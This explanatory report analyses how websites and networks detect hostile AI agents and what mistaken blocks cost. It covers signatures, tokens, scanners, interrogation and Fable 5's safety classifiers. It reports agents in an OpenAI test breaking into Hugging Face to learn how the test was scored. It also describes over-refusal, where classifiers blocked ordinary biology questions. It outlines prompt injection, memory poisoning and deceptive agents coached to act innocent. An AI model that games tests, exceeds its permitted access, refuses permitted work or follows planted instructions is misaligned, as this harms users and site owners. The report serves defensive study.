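Other companies get different numbers mainly because they count different things. Cloudflare, which delivers and protects more than a fifth of the web, counts every request. IBM's *The web's top user?* reports Cloudflare's June figure and some experts' doubts about what it means. MediaPost's *Human Traffic Slows, Automation Grows 8 Times Faster* has an estimate from HUMAN Security, which sells bot detection. *AI bots now account for 13% of all web traffic* (Benjamin, 2026) reports a count by 51Degrees, which identifies the devices visiting websites.

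| Measured by | What it counted | Automated share | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare, June 2026 | All web requests | 57.6% | – |
| HUMAN Security, 2026 | Traffic on sites it protects | About 50% | About 2% (agents) |
| 51Degrees, September 2026 | Web traffic | – | 13% (all AI bots) |
| Packer, November 2026 | Visitors running a full browser | 44% | 0.2% (agents) |

Packer explains most of the gap with Cloudflare. Among requests for JSON, a data format that programs inside a full browser often request, Cloudflare classifies 39% as bots, which is close to 44%. The tenfold gap between Packer's 0.2% and HUMAN's 2% is harder to explain, especially since HUMAN's figure is older and agent traffic has been growing. HUMAN may use a broader definition, or its customers, many in retail, media and travel, may attract more agents.

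Headline claims about agent traffic sometimes include other automated traffic. In the Cloudflare report *Content Independence Day, one year on*, Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear write that "agent traffic" crossed a historic threshold this year, but their threshold is for all non-human traffic. Much of that traffic comes from crawlers, programs that copy pages in bulk. In June, 52% of requests from crawlers whose purpose Cloudflare could identify were for training AI models. Training crawlers may annoy website owners, but they do not log in to accounts or buy anything.

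Traffic from agents that act on websites is growing quickly from almost nothing. Fortune (2026) cites HUMAN's estimate that it rose 7,851% in a year, or about eightyfold. *AI agent traffic is now a two-company town* (Rijo, 2026) reports that HUMAN saw 2.6 times as many agent requests in October as in September. Meta's Muse, which launched on 8 September, sent 59% of them, and three OpenAI products sent about 30%. *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that DataDome, another detection company, saw a smaller rise in AI agent traffic, 41.5% over the third quarter. Packer thinks it is too early to extrapolate, and compares doing so to predicting a toddler's height from a newborn's growth rate.

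Most agents still only browse. In HUMAN's October data, 85% of agent requests went to product and search pages and 1.9% reached a checkout. Microsoft found that 25% of agent sessions reached a checkout, which is compatible because a single session contains many requests. Rijo (2026) reports in *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds* that AI requests to login pages, where fraud is a concern, rose eightfold in six months.

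None of these figures gives the share of agents that are hostile. An agent is hostile if it causes harm, whether because its operator intends it, an outsider has hijacked it, or it is acting against its operator's wishes. HUMAN Security's *The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report* (2026) has the closest figure, which puts the rates of benign and malicious automation within half of one percent of each other. If both rates are sizeable, nearly half of the automated activity on the sites it covers is malicious, far more than the share of hostile aircraft any air defence crew would find over a civil airway. But the figure covers every kind of automation, on sites that pay for protection, and relies on HUMAN's judgement of what is malicious.

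That judgement is difficult because, as HUMAN itself says, an agent that quickly browses a shop's products and pays may be somebody's shopping assistant or part of a fraud operation, and the two behave the same way.

### What does a signed request prove?

A program that visits a website normally identifies itself in a line of text, where it can put any name. PPC Land's *AI agents are now buying things and fraud looks identical* reports HUMAN's finding that a significant portion of the requests labeled as coming from ChatGPT, Mistral and Perplexity bots did not come from those companies' systems. The line is about as trustworthy as a Mode III transponder reply, which an Iranian fighter could send as easily as an airliner could.

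Web Bot Auth, a scheme that Cloudflare and others have developed through the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, replaces the claim with a signature:

1. The agent's developer generates two linked keys, keeps the private one secret and publishes the other at its own web address.
2. For each request, the developer's software uses the private key to sign the name of the site and a short period of validity.
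3. The site fetches the public key and checks that the signature matches.

A valid Web Bot Auth signature proves that somebody holding the developer's private key sent this request to this site at about this time. A copied signature does not work on another site or a week later. Web Bot Auth is better in one respect than Mode IV, the encrypted military reply. Both sides of a Mode IV exchange need the secret key, so armed forces cannot give it to airlines. A site can check a Web Bot Auth signature without being able to forge one, so a developer can let every site check.

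The signature does not show who the agent's user is, what the user asked for, or whether the agent is still doing it. Even an honest, well-known visitor's purpose can be unclear. Weiss and colleagues complain that more than a third of crawler activity comes from programs that gather pages for several purposes. Google uses its crawler to collect pages for both its search engine and its AI products, so a site owner who recognizes the crawler still cannot tell what a particular visit is for.

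Few AI agents sign their requests yet. Meta began signing some requests from its Muse agent around 12 October without announcing it, but few of the agent's requests carried a signature by the end of the month, according to *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026). *AI agents surge on protected transactions, Arkose says* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that between July and September, 97.7% of the agent sessions Arkose Labs considered legitimate included no verified disclosure of identity. Arkose sells protection against online fraud.

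A missing identity is therefore very weak evidence that an agent is hostile. Even if hostile agents never disclosed their identity, they would be only 1 / 0.977, or about 1.02, times as likely as legitimate agents to leave it out. If nine in ten legitimate agents disclosed theirs, hostile agents would be 10 times as likely to leave it out. This could change quickly, because Meta and OpenAI sent 89% of the agent requests in HUMAN's October data and could decide to sign all of theirs.

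But a hostile agent can also pretend to be a person using an ordinary browser. People do not sign their requests, so a site cannot turn away every unsigned visitor. It first has to work out whether an unsigned visitor is an agent.

### What does a user's permission prove?

Sites can also require an agent to show that a particular user sent it. The usual method is OAuth, a standard that apps have long used to access people's calendars and mail. The user logs in to the service and approves a list of permissions, and the service gives the agent a token, a string of characters that it presents with each request. The token shows that somebody with access to the account approved the agent's use of it. A token can let an agent read mail but not send any, and the service can cancel it without the user changing their password.

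Many agents don't use a token. An agent working inside the user's own browser is already logged in wherever the user is, so its activity looks to the site like the user's. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) points out that agents on office computers similarly run with their user's privileges. Arkose's figure suggests that few of the agents visiting websites offer separate proof of who they are acting for, although it may not capture every use of tokens.

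Payment companies have gone further, perhaps because they need to know who bears the loss when a purchase goes wrong. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, builds on Web Bot Auth and lets a shop check whether Visa has approved an agent and whether the agent is there to browse or pay. Mastercard's Agent Pay gives an agent its own substitute card number. Under Google's Agent Payments Protocol, the user signs a "mandate", a digital record of what the agent may buy, which the shop and the bank can compare with the actual purchase.

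There seems to be no public count of purchases made under these schemes, but the number is unlikely to be large, since 1.9% of agent requests reach a checkout. Some agents also pay in a simpler way. Packer mentions people photographing a credit card for xAI's Grok Bot, and the shop then probably sees an ordinary card payment.

All of these credentials can be stolen. In August 2025 attackers stole the tokens of Drift, an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites, and used them to copy customer data that hundreds of companies stored with Salesforce. The tokens were genuine, so Salesforce had no reason to refuse them until someone noticed unusual use.

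Hijacking is harder to detect because the legitimate agent still holds its own credential. In prompt injection, a common form of hijacking, an attacker plants instructions in a web page or message that the agent reads, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user.

| Credential | What it proves | What a thief gains | What happens if someone hijacks the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed request | The developer's software sent the request | With the private key, the power to pose as that developer's agents until sites stop trusting the key | The signature stays valid |
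| User's token | Somebody with access to the account approved this use | Everything the token allows, until it expires or the service cancels it | The token stays valid, but its permissions limit the damage |
| Payment mandate | The user approved this purchase, or these limits | At most, a purchase within the approved limits | The agent cannot alter an exact basket, but it has room to cheat within a general instruction |

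The mandate comes closest to recording what the user wants. If the user has signed for one pair of shoes from one shop at one price, a hijacked agent cannot change any of that without invalidating the signature. But people use agents partly to avoid approving every detail. If the user signs an instruction to buy running shoes for under $100, a hijacked agent can choose a fraudulent seller charging $99.

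### When the developer is known and the agent still attacks

An agent can also do harm without any theft or hijacking. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI test of cybersecurity skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 agents had joined the attack, mainly, it seemed, to learn how the test was scored.

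OpenAI is one of the best-known developers in the world and had not asked its agents to do this. If the agents had signed every request, the signatures would have correctly identified the sender but would not have helped Hugging Face recognise the danger. Hugging Face's staff would have known whom to call, which could shorten an attack, but only after somebody had recognised it as one.

### Whose permission makes an agent legitimate?

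An agent is legitimate if it does what an authorised person or organisation asked, within the rules of the systems it uses. In a dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity, an agent did what an authorised user asked, but the companies disagree about whether it followed the rules of the system it was using.

Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an agent that can shop in the user's Amazon account. Amazon told Perplexity to stop, then sued in November 2025, accusing it of disguising the agent as an ordinary Google Chrome browser and of breaking federal and California computer fraud laws. Perplexity answered that the agent acts for the customer, with the customer's permission, and so needs none from Amazon. It also accused Amazon of caring mostly about showing advertisements to shoppers.

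In March 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco, Maxine Chesney, granted Amazon a preliminary injunction that would have kept Comet out of customers' accounts. Chesney found that Amazon was likely to show that the agent had the customers' permission but not Amazon's. An appeals court put the order on hold later that month.

Both positions have merit. A shop can set rules for visitors, and a disguised agent makes the shop's fraud checks less reliable, whatever the agent is doing. But a customer is allowed to ask a friend to order something, and Amazon has its own shopping assistant to protect. If a site's owner alone decides which agents are legitimate, it can class a competitor's agent as hostile.

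Better detection could not settle this, because nobody doubted what Comet was or what it was doing. Comet sent only 3.6% of agent requests in HUMAN's October data, but the same question arises for Muse, which can also log in and buy things for its users. When a security company publishes the share of legitimate agents or a detector's false-alarm rate, that number also depends on whose permission the company thought was necessary.

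### Programs that behave alike

A defender who cannot identify a program can examine its behaviour. Canale and Soulis tested this approach on the simpler problem of finding any AI agent, hostile or not, among the programs on a Windows computer.

They argue that every agent has a behavioural twin, a harmless program whose observable actions match the agent's. For example, an agent might be a script that keeps contacting an AI model over the internet and passing commands to the computer's command line. If the model were replaced with another online service, such as a catalogue of software packages, the script would be ordinary automation that acts in the same way. A rule based only on behaviour must classify both the same way, so it either misses the agent or flags the harmless script.

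Canale and Soulis built 12 artificial agents, three twins and six other harmless workloads, such as installing a software package, and ran each five times. They compared their own detector with two simple rules. The first rule flagged any program with an encrypted web connection and a command line running beneath it, and the second applied the same test only to programs that run scripts. Their detector also checks whether the service at the other end of the connection is a known AI provider.

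| Detector | Agents caught (of 12) | Twins flagged (of 3) | Other harmless work flagged (of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour rule, script-running programs only | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| Behaviour rule, any program | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| Behaviour plus identity of the service | 12 | 0 | 0 |

On the first author's own computer, the broader rule also flagged a popular code editor and part of Windows itself.

The perfect score in the last row overstates how well the detector works, as its makers acknowledge. They had corrected its rules after seeing it fail on some of these same tests, and they scanned each agent within seconds of its start, when it was easiest to see. The detector found two of the 12 agents in only three runs out of five. When an agent worked in short bursts at random moments, the detector caught it in 15 of 40 scans. All the tests ran on one machine. The detector raised no false alarms on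 nine harmless workloads, but with so few workloads, the true false-alarm rate could still be above a quarter.

The study also shows why recognising hostility is harder. Checking which service an agent contacts works because its twin contacts a different one. But a hostile agent and a legitimate one can use the same AI model, run inside the same program and issue the same commands. They may differ only in who asked for the work, or in whether that person was entitled to ask. Canale and Soulis make a similar point about office computers, where agents mostly do what employees have asked and what matters is whether the employer has authorised the tool.

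The argument is weaker when a detector has richer behavioural evidence. Real agents rarely behave exactly like ordinary scripts, and Canale and Soulis accept that a detector could use the timing of an AI model's replies, though they did not test this. Timing would help separate agents from scripts, but it is less clear whether it would separate a thief's agent from a customer's.

### False alarms on ordinary tools and ordinary work

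Detectors that look for malice directly also have trouble with harmless activity. Agents use tools, small programs that let them do things like search a database or send a message, and anyone can publish one. In *MalTool*, Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) ran six scanners on 4,846 presumed-harmless tools from public catalogues. The tools came from 1,147 code repositories, and the scanners judged each repository as a whole.

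At least one of the six scanners flagged between 51% and 82% of the repositories, depending on the type of tool, and about two-thirds overall. Two of the researchers then independently read the code of 200 randomly chosen flagged tools and found nothing explicitly malicious. Given that result, up to about 1.5% of the flagged tools could still be malicious, so nearly all the alarms were false.

The combined figure makes scanners in general look worse than they are. Most of the alarms came from one scanner, Bandit, which flagged 51% to 82% of repositories. It looks for insecure programming, which is common in honest code. Of the three scanners designed for agents' tools, one flagged at most 2% of repositories in any category, and the other two flagged roughly a quarter to a half in most categories. VirusTotal, a service that combines many antivirus programs, flagged none. A scanner that hardly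 ever raises an alarm will have a low false-alarm rate, so a low rate is impressive only if the scanner also catches malicious tools.

A legitimate tool often looks suspicious because of the job it does. A backup tool has to read files and send them to another computer, and so does a tool that steals them. The difference is who owns the other computer and whether the user agreed, and a scanner may be unable to tell this from the code.

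Leong (2026) ran into this problem with a detector described in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*. Some agents keep notes between sessions, and an attacker can plant a false note that later leads the agent to send private information to the wrong person. Leong's detector checked the record of the agent's actions for a memory lookup followed by a sent message. In the settings he studied, the attack could not succeed without that sequence, which appeared in all 289 successful attacks that he counted.

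The detector did very well at separating successful attacks from failed ones. But an assistant that looks up a colleague's address and sends an email takes the same steps as a successful attack. In 4,160 trials with 13 AI models, the detector's false-alarm rate on harmless sessions was between 24.7% and 57.6%. The rate was 100% on harmless sessions in which the agent looked something up and then sent a message. If one session in 100 were an attack, at most 3.85% of the alarms would be correct.

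Leong tried adding a check on the recipient, but a rule that treated outside addresses as suspicious flagged all 129 legitimate business emails to outsiders. Combining it with the original detector still flagged 45%. An earlier version of the paper recommended the detector as a first filter, but Leong withdrew that advice. He now describes the sequence as necessary for an attack, not as a sign of malice. An aircraft's approach towards a ship is similarly weak evidence of hostile intent.

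These were laboratory sessions. The rate in a real office would depend on how often agents there look things up before writing to people, which is probably most of the job for many assistants.

### Asking the agent

A network defender can also question an agent, and unlike most of the warnings sent to Iran Air 655, the questions reach it. Al-Lawati, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *Moderation by Interrogation* with agents modelled on those of Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post. Some had secret instructions to advertise a product, promote a political view, extract information from other agents or post spam, while appearing to be ordinary members.

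Their system works in four steps:

1. A moderating AI model reads the agent's post and estimates the probability of each of five motives, one of them honest participation.
2. It asks up to three questions. One is about how the agent came to write the post, one requests details that the moderator could check, and one is a confident accusation for the agent to correct.
3. After each answer, it calculates how likely those words would be from an agent with each motive, and updates the probabilities with Bayes' rule.
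4. It flags the agent if the four bad motives together reach at least 50%.

In the communities used to tune the system, it caught 67% of malicious agents and flagged 9% of harmless ones. In other communities, it caught 58% and flagged 7%. Questioning helped most with short comments, which gave the moderator little other evidence, but it also led to more harmless agents being flagged there than among longer posts.

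Al-Lawati and colleagues also told the malicious agents to behave innocently if a moderator questioned them. The system then caught slightly more of them, 71% and 63%, apparently because agents that suddenly acted innocent did not sound like real members of the community. A version in which an AI model simply read the same conversation and gave its opinion lost 11 to 13 percentage points under this trick.

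The results are encouraging, but the test was artificial. An AI model wrote the agents' instructions, and the agents ran on three small models that are much weaker than those behind the agents people use now. A more capable model might lie better. More than 40% of the test posts came from malicious agents, so most alarms were correct. If one agent in 100 were malicious, only about 7% of alarms would be correct at the same error rates. Al-Lawati and colleagues also left out agents that have harmless instructions but do damage by accident, and asking about hidden motives may not reveal much about those agents.

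### What can a network defender see that a radar crew cannot?

The case for optimism is that these studies gave detectors only part of the available evidence. A radar crew sees a moving point and perhaps a transponder code, and has a few minutes to decide. A company defending its own network can read a program's code, record everything it does and run a copy in isolation. It can question an agent for as long as it likes, and hold a payment while it asks the customer whether the order is genuine. This last check may be the most useful, since the customer knows what the agent was supposed to do.

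Better records can also help detectors catch some attacks they would otherwise miss. Leong's detector missed attacks when the surrounding software fetched the planted note, because the log covered only the agent's own actions. Existing logging standards allow a company to record those fetches too. That lets the defender see where a piece of information came from, though it doesn't reduce the false alarms on ordinary email. Collecting the evidence can be quick. Canale and Soulis's detector scanned a computer in about a sixth of a second.

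The weak point in this argument is that no single defender has all the evidence. A website's operator can see an agent's requests but not the instructions behind them. The agent's developer may be able to read the instructions but does not know the website's rules or whether an account is stolen. An employer can monitor its own laptops, within the limits of privacy law. Canale and Soulis designed their detector not to read the content of employees' work. Similarly, the coordination centre in Tehran had Flight 752's flight plan and the launcher crew had the radar track, and neither was enough alone.

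Defenders also do not always use the evidence they could get. When DataDome sent ten kinds of test bot to 21,491 popular websites, 65.3% of the sites let all ten in and only 2.4% stopped them all, according to Rijo's article on the test. Some sites that let bots in may have nothing worth protecting, some may welcome bots, and others may fear turning away customers by mistake.

Good records help investigators after an attack. METR could examine what the agents that attacked Hugging Face had done and how they had reasoned, whereas investigators still don't know why the Buk crew fired on Malaysia Airlines 17. But METR published its findings in August, too late to help defenders during the July break-in.

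## What happens when an automatic defence blocks the wrong agent?

A defender who cannot tell in time whether an agent is hostile can wait for a person to decide or let software act on the alarm. If software acts, it will block some legitimate agents. The harm depends largely on whether the defender can undo the block.

### The case for acting without a person

The main argument for automatic response is speed. *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed*, a May 2026 opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, cites the Zero Day Clock, which security researchers maintain to track the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first attack that uses it. That average fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025, and below a week and then a day in 2026. The tracker's projection for 2028 is one minute.

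David Geer, a technology journalist, describes the problem from a company's point of view in *The Intent Architect* (2026), a prize essay for AFCEA, a military communications association. In the attack he imagines, an overworked analyst takes 20 minutes to look at an alarm, by which time the data has gone. Geer wants people to set the goals in advance and let software isolate suspicious machines at once. Executives quoted in CRN's *Automating More Security Decisions Key To Keeping Up With AI Attacks* agree, though some work for firms that advise on such systems. Feaver and Geers made a milder version of the argument in a 2017 book, comparing network defenders with the commanders whom President Eisenhower authorised in advance to use nuclear weapons if there was no time to ask him.

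The Cipher Brief piece adds that a human check may do little good. Microsoft had engineers in China maintain American government systems, and paid less skilled "escorts" in the United States to enter the changes, which the escorts often did not understand. If the people who approve a defence's actions cannot check them either, their approval slows the defence without making it safer.

Supporters can also point to Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot, which can already select and engage targets without a human under defined conditions, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026). The Pentagon's 2023 policy on autonomous weapons exempts some defensive systems from senior-level review, including those that protect bases from "attempted time-critical or saturation attacks", according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment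 of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). Defense One (2025) quotes a commander on taking people out of decisions about drone defence: "We will push the boundaries on that, because we have to."

This precedent is limited because the exemption for bases covers only weapons that an operator supervises and that fire at objects, not people. The Department of Defense directive also excludes cyberspace capabilities, so it neither permits nor restricts automatic network defence.

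The speed figures are also weak evidence. The Zero Day Clock measures how soon anyone first exploits a flaw. A short time is a reason to repair software faster, but it doesn't show how quickly an intruder gets through a particular company's network. Geer's figure of 20 minutes comes from an invented example. Schneier, Adkins and Evron (2025), in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, accept that AI attacks may not develop as they fear. But two decades ago worms were already infecting most of the computers vulnerable to them within minutes, so the fastest attacks probably do move too quickly for people to respond. Defenders therefore still have to choose what the software should do before a person arrives.

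### What does a mistake cost?

A missile destroys what it hits, but a network defender can slow an agent down, question it, cut it off from other machines or restore the files it changed. The threshold for firing is Cw / (Cw + Cm), where Cm is the harm from a miss. If a response would stop only part of the damage, only that part counts in Cm.

Suppose a hostile agent on a company's network would do $1 million of damage if left alone. The other figures here are also invented.

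| Response | Cost if the agent is legitimate | Damage prevented if it is hostile | Better than doing nothing if the chance of hostility is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow it for ten minutes | $5 | 50% | 0.001% (1 in 100,000) |
| Isolate it for an hour | $200 | 90% | 0.02% (1 in 4,500) |
| Delete it and all its work | $100,000 | 100% | 9% (1 in 11) |

The probability threshold for isolating the agent is about 400 times lower than the threshold for deleting it. An alarm with a 1% chance of being right therefore justifies isolation but not deletion.

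Deleting an agent also requires stronger evidence when the defender can isolate it instead. Deletion has a lower expected loss than doing nothing once the chance that the agent is hostile passes 9%, but it has a lower expected loss than isolation only above about 50%, even without counting what the defender might learn during the hour of isolation. The best answer to the argument from speed is that if software can isolate an agent in a second, a person can take 20 minutes to decide what to do next. The speed of attacks therefore justifies automatic isolation much better than automatic deletion.

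American authorities made a similar choice in 2011 against Coreflood, a network of more than two million infected computers. *Active Cyber Defense*, by Denning and Strawser, describes how a non-profit organisation replaced the criminals' control servers with its own, with a court's permission. When an infected computer contacted the new servers for instructions, they sent a command to stop the malicious program. The program restarted whenever the computer rebooted, and the servers stopped it again. The authorities left it to the computers' owners to remove the program. Denning and Strawser think most of the ethical difficulty arises when a defence reaches into other people's networks, partly because the apparent attacker may be an innocent person whose computer has been hijacked.

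This calculation assumes that a mistaken isolation can be undone. If the undo failed in one case in 500, at a cost of $100,000, the average cost of a mistake would double from $200 to $400.

### A graded response in use

The AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that the model was skilled enough at hacking and biology to be dangerous in the wrong hands, so separate AI systems called classifiers screen its conversations. If they flag a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it and the user gets a notice. When the classifiers flag a harmless question by mistake, the user still gets an answer, but from a weaker model.

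Blocking a harmless request by mistake does fairly little damage, so Anthropic could act on slight suspicion. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a deliberate "safety margin" of requests that the classifiers block although they are probably harmless. At launch, the margin covered nearly all biology requests because misuse could be catastrophic, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

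Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure includes any real misuse, so the false-alarm rate per session must be a little lower, but most alarms were probably false. If 5% of sessions triggered the safeguards and one session in 1,000 was malicious, at most 2% of the alarms were correct.

An outside test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, put 120 multiple-choice exam questions to Fable 5, 15 from each of eight subjects. Fable 5's safeguards blocked 43 of them, or 36%. Opus 4.8 answered all 120.

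| Subject | Blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| Mathematics, philosophy, econometrics | 0 each |

One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. The 36% is high partly because half the subjects were close to the topics Anthropic was guarding, so it does not contradict the 5%. A biology teacher and a programmer would have had very different experiences with the same safeguard.

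Security researchers also had trouble with ordinary work. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* quotes IBM's Valentina Palmiotti as saying the model refused even to read a blog post.

The response was also less graduated in practice than in theory. The exam test ran through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, where a flagged question produced an error message instead of an answer from Opus. When several agents work together, one such error can halt the agent directing the others. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8.

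One Anthropic safeguard, which covered requests about developing advanced language models, gave users no sign that it had acted. Fortune (2026) reported complaints from researchers. In an explanation that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, Anthropic said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, whereas a hidden one can be narrower and cause fewer false alarms. The company called its decision to hide the safeguard "the wrong tradeoff" and made it visible. It was right to, because someone who does not know that a defence has acted against them cannot ask for a correction.

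False alarms have since fallen. In August Anthropic said that an update had cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. With Fable 5.1 in September, users of Claude Code could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. Part of the second improvement comes from a rule change, since Fable 5.1 is allowed to search for software flaws and Fable 5 was not. Anthropic says the safeguards still trigger more often than those of Opus 5, another recent model. Without a matching figure for dangerous requests that get through, it is hard to know how much the classifiers have improved and how much Anthropic has just made them less strict.

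### When one vendor's error reaches everyone

The invented cost of $200 per wrongful isolation is based on mistakes happening one at a time. Many organisations buy their defences from the same few companies, so one fault can block all of their users at once.

On 18 November 2025 a fault in Cloudflare's bot detection took down much of the company's network. Cloudflare (2025) published this sequence the same day:

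1. At 11:05 GMT engineers changed the permissions on a database.
2. As a result, a routine query began to return duplicate entries. The query builds a file of features, the traits of a request that the bot detector uses to judge whether a visitor is automated.
3. The file doubled in size and went out to every machine on the network, as a fresh version does every few minutes.
4. The software had room for 200 features and normally used about 60. The new file exceeded the limit, the software crashed, and visitors to customers' websites began to see error pages.

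An older version of the software kept running but gave every visitor a bot score of zero, and low scores indicate bots. Customers who had set Cloudflare to block bots therefore turned away large numbers of legitimate visitors. The system treated missing information as evidence of a threat, like an air defence crew that treats a missing transponder reply as hostile.

Cloudflare's engineers at first suspected an attack. There had been several large attacks recently, and the company's status page, which is hosted outside Cloudflare, failed at the same time. The network also kept recovering and failing again, because at first only some of the new files were bad. The engineers installed a good file at 14:30, about three hours after the first errors.

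Undoing the block was hard for customers too. Most could not log in to the control panel, because the login page relied on another Cloudflare check that was down. Some may have routed their traffic around Cloudflare, which would also have removed its protection. Krebs (2025) quotes Nicole Scott of the security firm Replica Cyber, who suggested that companies ask who had approved emergency routing changes during the outage and whether anyone planned to reverse them.

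CrowdStrike's failure on 19 July 2024 was worse, because the repair could not reach many of the broken machines. CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows. That morning it sent out a file describing a new kind of suspicious behaviour. The file called for 21 inputs but the software supplied only 20, and Windows crashed when the software tried to read the missing one. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers had crashed by then. Many crashed again on every restart before they could download the correction, so somebody had to delete the file by hand. If all 8.5 million had needed half an hour of work each, the repair would have taken more than four million hours.

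Apart from Cloudflare's zero scores, neither company had misjudged a particular visitor or program. Both cases are better evidence of how defences break than of how often they pick the wrong target.

Vendors can release changes in stages. If Cloudflare had sent each new file to 1% of its machines for five minutes first, the fault would probably have stayed small, though the defence would have run five minutes behind. Each file would have needed its own trial, because some of that morning's files were good and others were faulty. A vendor can also decide in advance what its software does when the detector fails. Without a working detector, the best estimate of the chance that a visitor is hostile is the base rate, so a site where hostile visitors are rare should let people in, and a payroll system probably should not.

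Cloudflare promised to check its own files as strictly as it checks users' input, and to add more ways to switch features off quickly. It then had another outage on 5 December, as ThousandEyes notes. The outage lasted about 25 minutes and began with a rushed change to protect customers from a newly disclosed flaw in React, a popular web programming library. Deploying a defence quickly helps against attackers but leaves less time to test it.

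### Declined payments and suspended accounts

Smaller mistakes happen constantly and attract little notice. Wrongly declined card payments are probably the most common, but there seems to be no independent count of them for 2025 or 2026. They are hard to count because a bank that refuses a payment doesn't learn whether it was fraudulent. It could find out by letting a small random sample of flagged payments through.

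Such refusals are often rational for the shop. Suppose a shop makes $10 on a $100 order and loses the $90 it paid for the goods if the order is fraudulent. Under the firing rule, it should refuse any order with more than a 10% chance of fraud, so it would turn away a customer who is 85% likely to be honest. If it can ask for confirmation instead, and one honest customer in ten gives up at that point, asking an honest customer costs it $1 on average. It should then ask whenever the chance of fraud is above about 1%, and seldom refuse outright. This calculation leaves out any harm to the customer, who may have needed the goods that day.

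An account suspension can be reversed only if somebody reviews the appeal. In 2025 the BBC reported on Instagram users whom the platform had wrongly accused of breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation. More than 100 people told the BBC that Meta, Instagram's owner, had banned them by mistake. Meta restored some accounts after journalists asked about them. These cases don't establish an error rate, but they show that a ban can take effect immediately and last for weeks, and that the accusation itself harms the user in the meantime.

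The largest recent suspension of AI users began on 12 June 2026, when the United States barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5. The order followed a report that Amazon researchers had got around Fable 5's safeguards, but Anthropic found that weaker public models could do the same things. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everybody. Users lost 19 days of work with Fable 5 before Anthropic restored it on 1 July. An air force that cannot tell airliners from bombers faces a similar choice over whether to close its airspace to all traffic.

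### Actions that nobody can take back

Some defensive actions have physical effects, such as a blackout, that reversing the action later does not undo. Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani (2026), in *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence*, consider an electricity grid whose operator may have to isolate a compromised substation within milliseconds to stop a failure from spreading. They add that isolating it can also disrupt neighbouring systems, possibly across a border.

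Hospitals have the same problem, because patients cannot always wait for a computer to start working again. Some hospitals postponed appointments and procedures during the CrowdStrike failure, and researchers at the University of California San Diego later found signs of disruption at 759 American hospitals.

Payments are a more mixed case. Many instant bank transfers are final within seconds, so a fraudulent one that gets through can't be reversed. This is a reason to use automatic holds. But a hold can also do harm, for example by delaying a house purchase due to complete that afternoon.

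The answer is to decide beforehand which actions software may take alone. The Cipher Brief piece, though critical of human review, recommends rules that distinguish reversible actions from irreversible ones. Grid operators already do something like this. Yazdinejad and colleagues write that automatic defences on grids may typically block or reroute network traffic, but may not operate physical switches without human authorisation. They describe fully independent defences as largely conceptual or at an early stage.

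This reply works less well in the most urgent versions of the grid example. If a failure would spread in milliseconds, requiring human authorisation amounts to deciding not to act. Engineers have long accepted automatic action against electrical faults, since protective relays cut off damaged lines without human approval. But a relay responds to a physical quantity such as excess current, while a cyber defence has to infer somebody's intentions. Designers also have to judge reversibility by what is connected to a machine. Isolating an office laptop for an hour is a nuisance, but isolating the computer that controls a ventilator might kill someone.

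### Attackers who provoke a block

An attacker can also use a defence as a weapon. Denning and Strawser give the example of a system that locks an account after three wrong passwords. This stops someone guessing the password, but it also lets anybody who knows a colleague's username lock the colleague out by deliberately getting it wrong three times.

Forged addresses allow the same trick on a larger scale. In October 2024 somebody sent probes across the internet with return addresses forged to match relays of the Tor network, a volunteer-run anonymity service unrelated to the missile launcher of the same name. Security systems reported the relays to their hosting companies, and a few relays went offline for a time. The scanner test described earlier, which flags a visitor after four failed connections, would also be vulnerable. An attacker could get an innocent address flagged by forging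 four requests from it to dead addresses, without needing to see a reply.

AI agents create new ways to trick a defence into blocking something harmless. Fable 5's safeguards blocked ordinary biology questions, so someone might stall an agent by hiding a paragraph about viruses in a web page it reads. If one error halts a whole team of agents, an attacker could stop them all with little effort. This is an inference from the exam test, which did not try such an attack.

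Defenders can make it harder for an attacker to get someone else blocked by acting on an identifier the attacker cannot use. For example, a site can slow password guesses from one address instead of locking the account, so the owner can still log in from elsewhere. If agents sign their requests, an outsider cannot forge malicious requests in their name. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says the company is working to take account of "trust signals". These could protect customers with a long record of ordinary use, but a new customer has no record.

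Signatures do not help against the hidden paragraph, because the legitimate agent reads it and sends the request that triggers the alarm. A narrower response than blocking the agent would help, such as discarding the page with the hidden text and letting the agent continue with the rest of its task. To do that, the defender needs a record of what the agent had read, so that they can work out which page caused the alarm.
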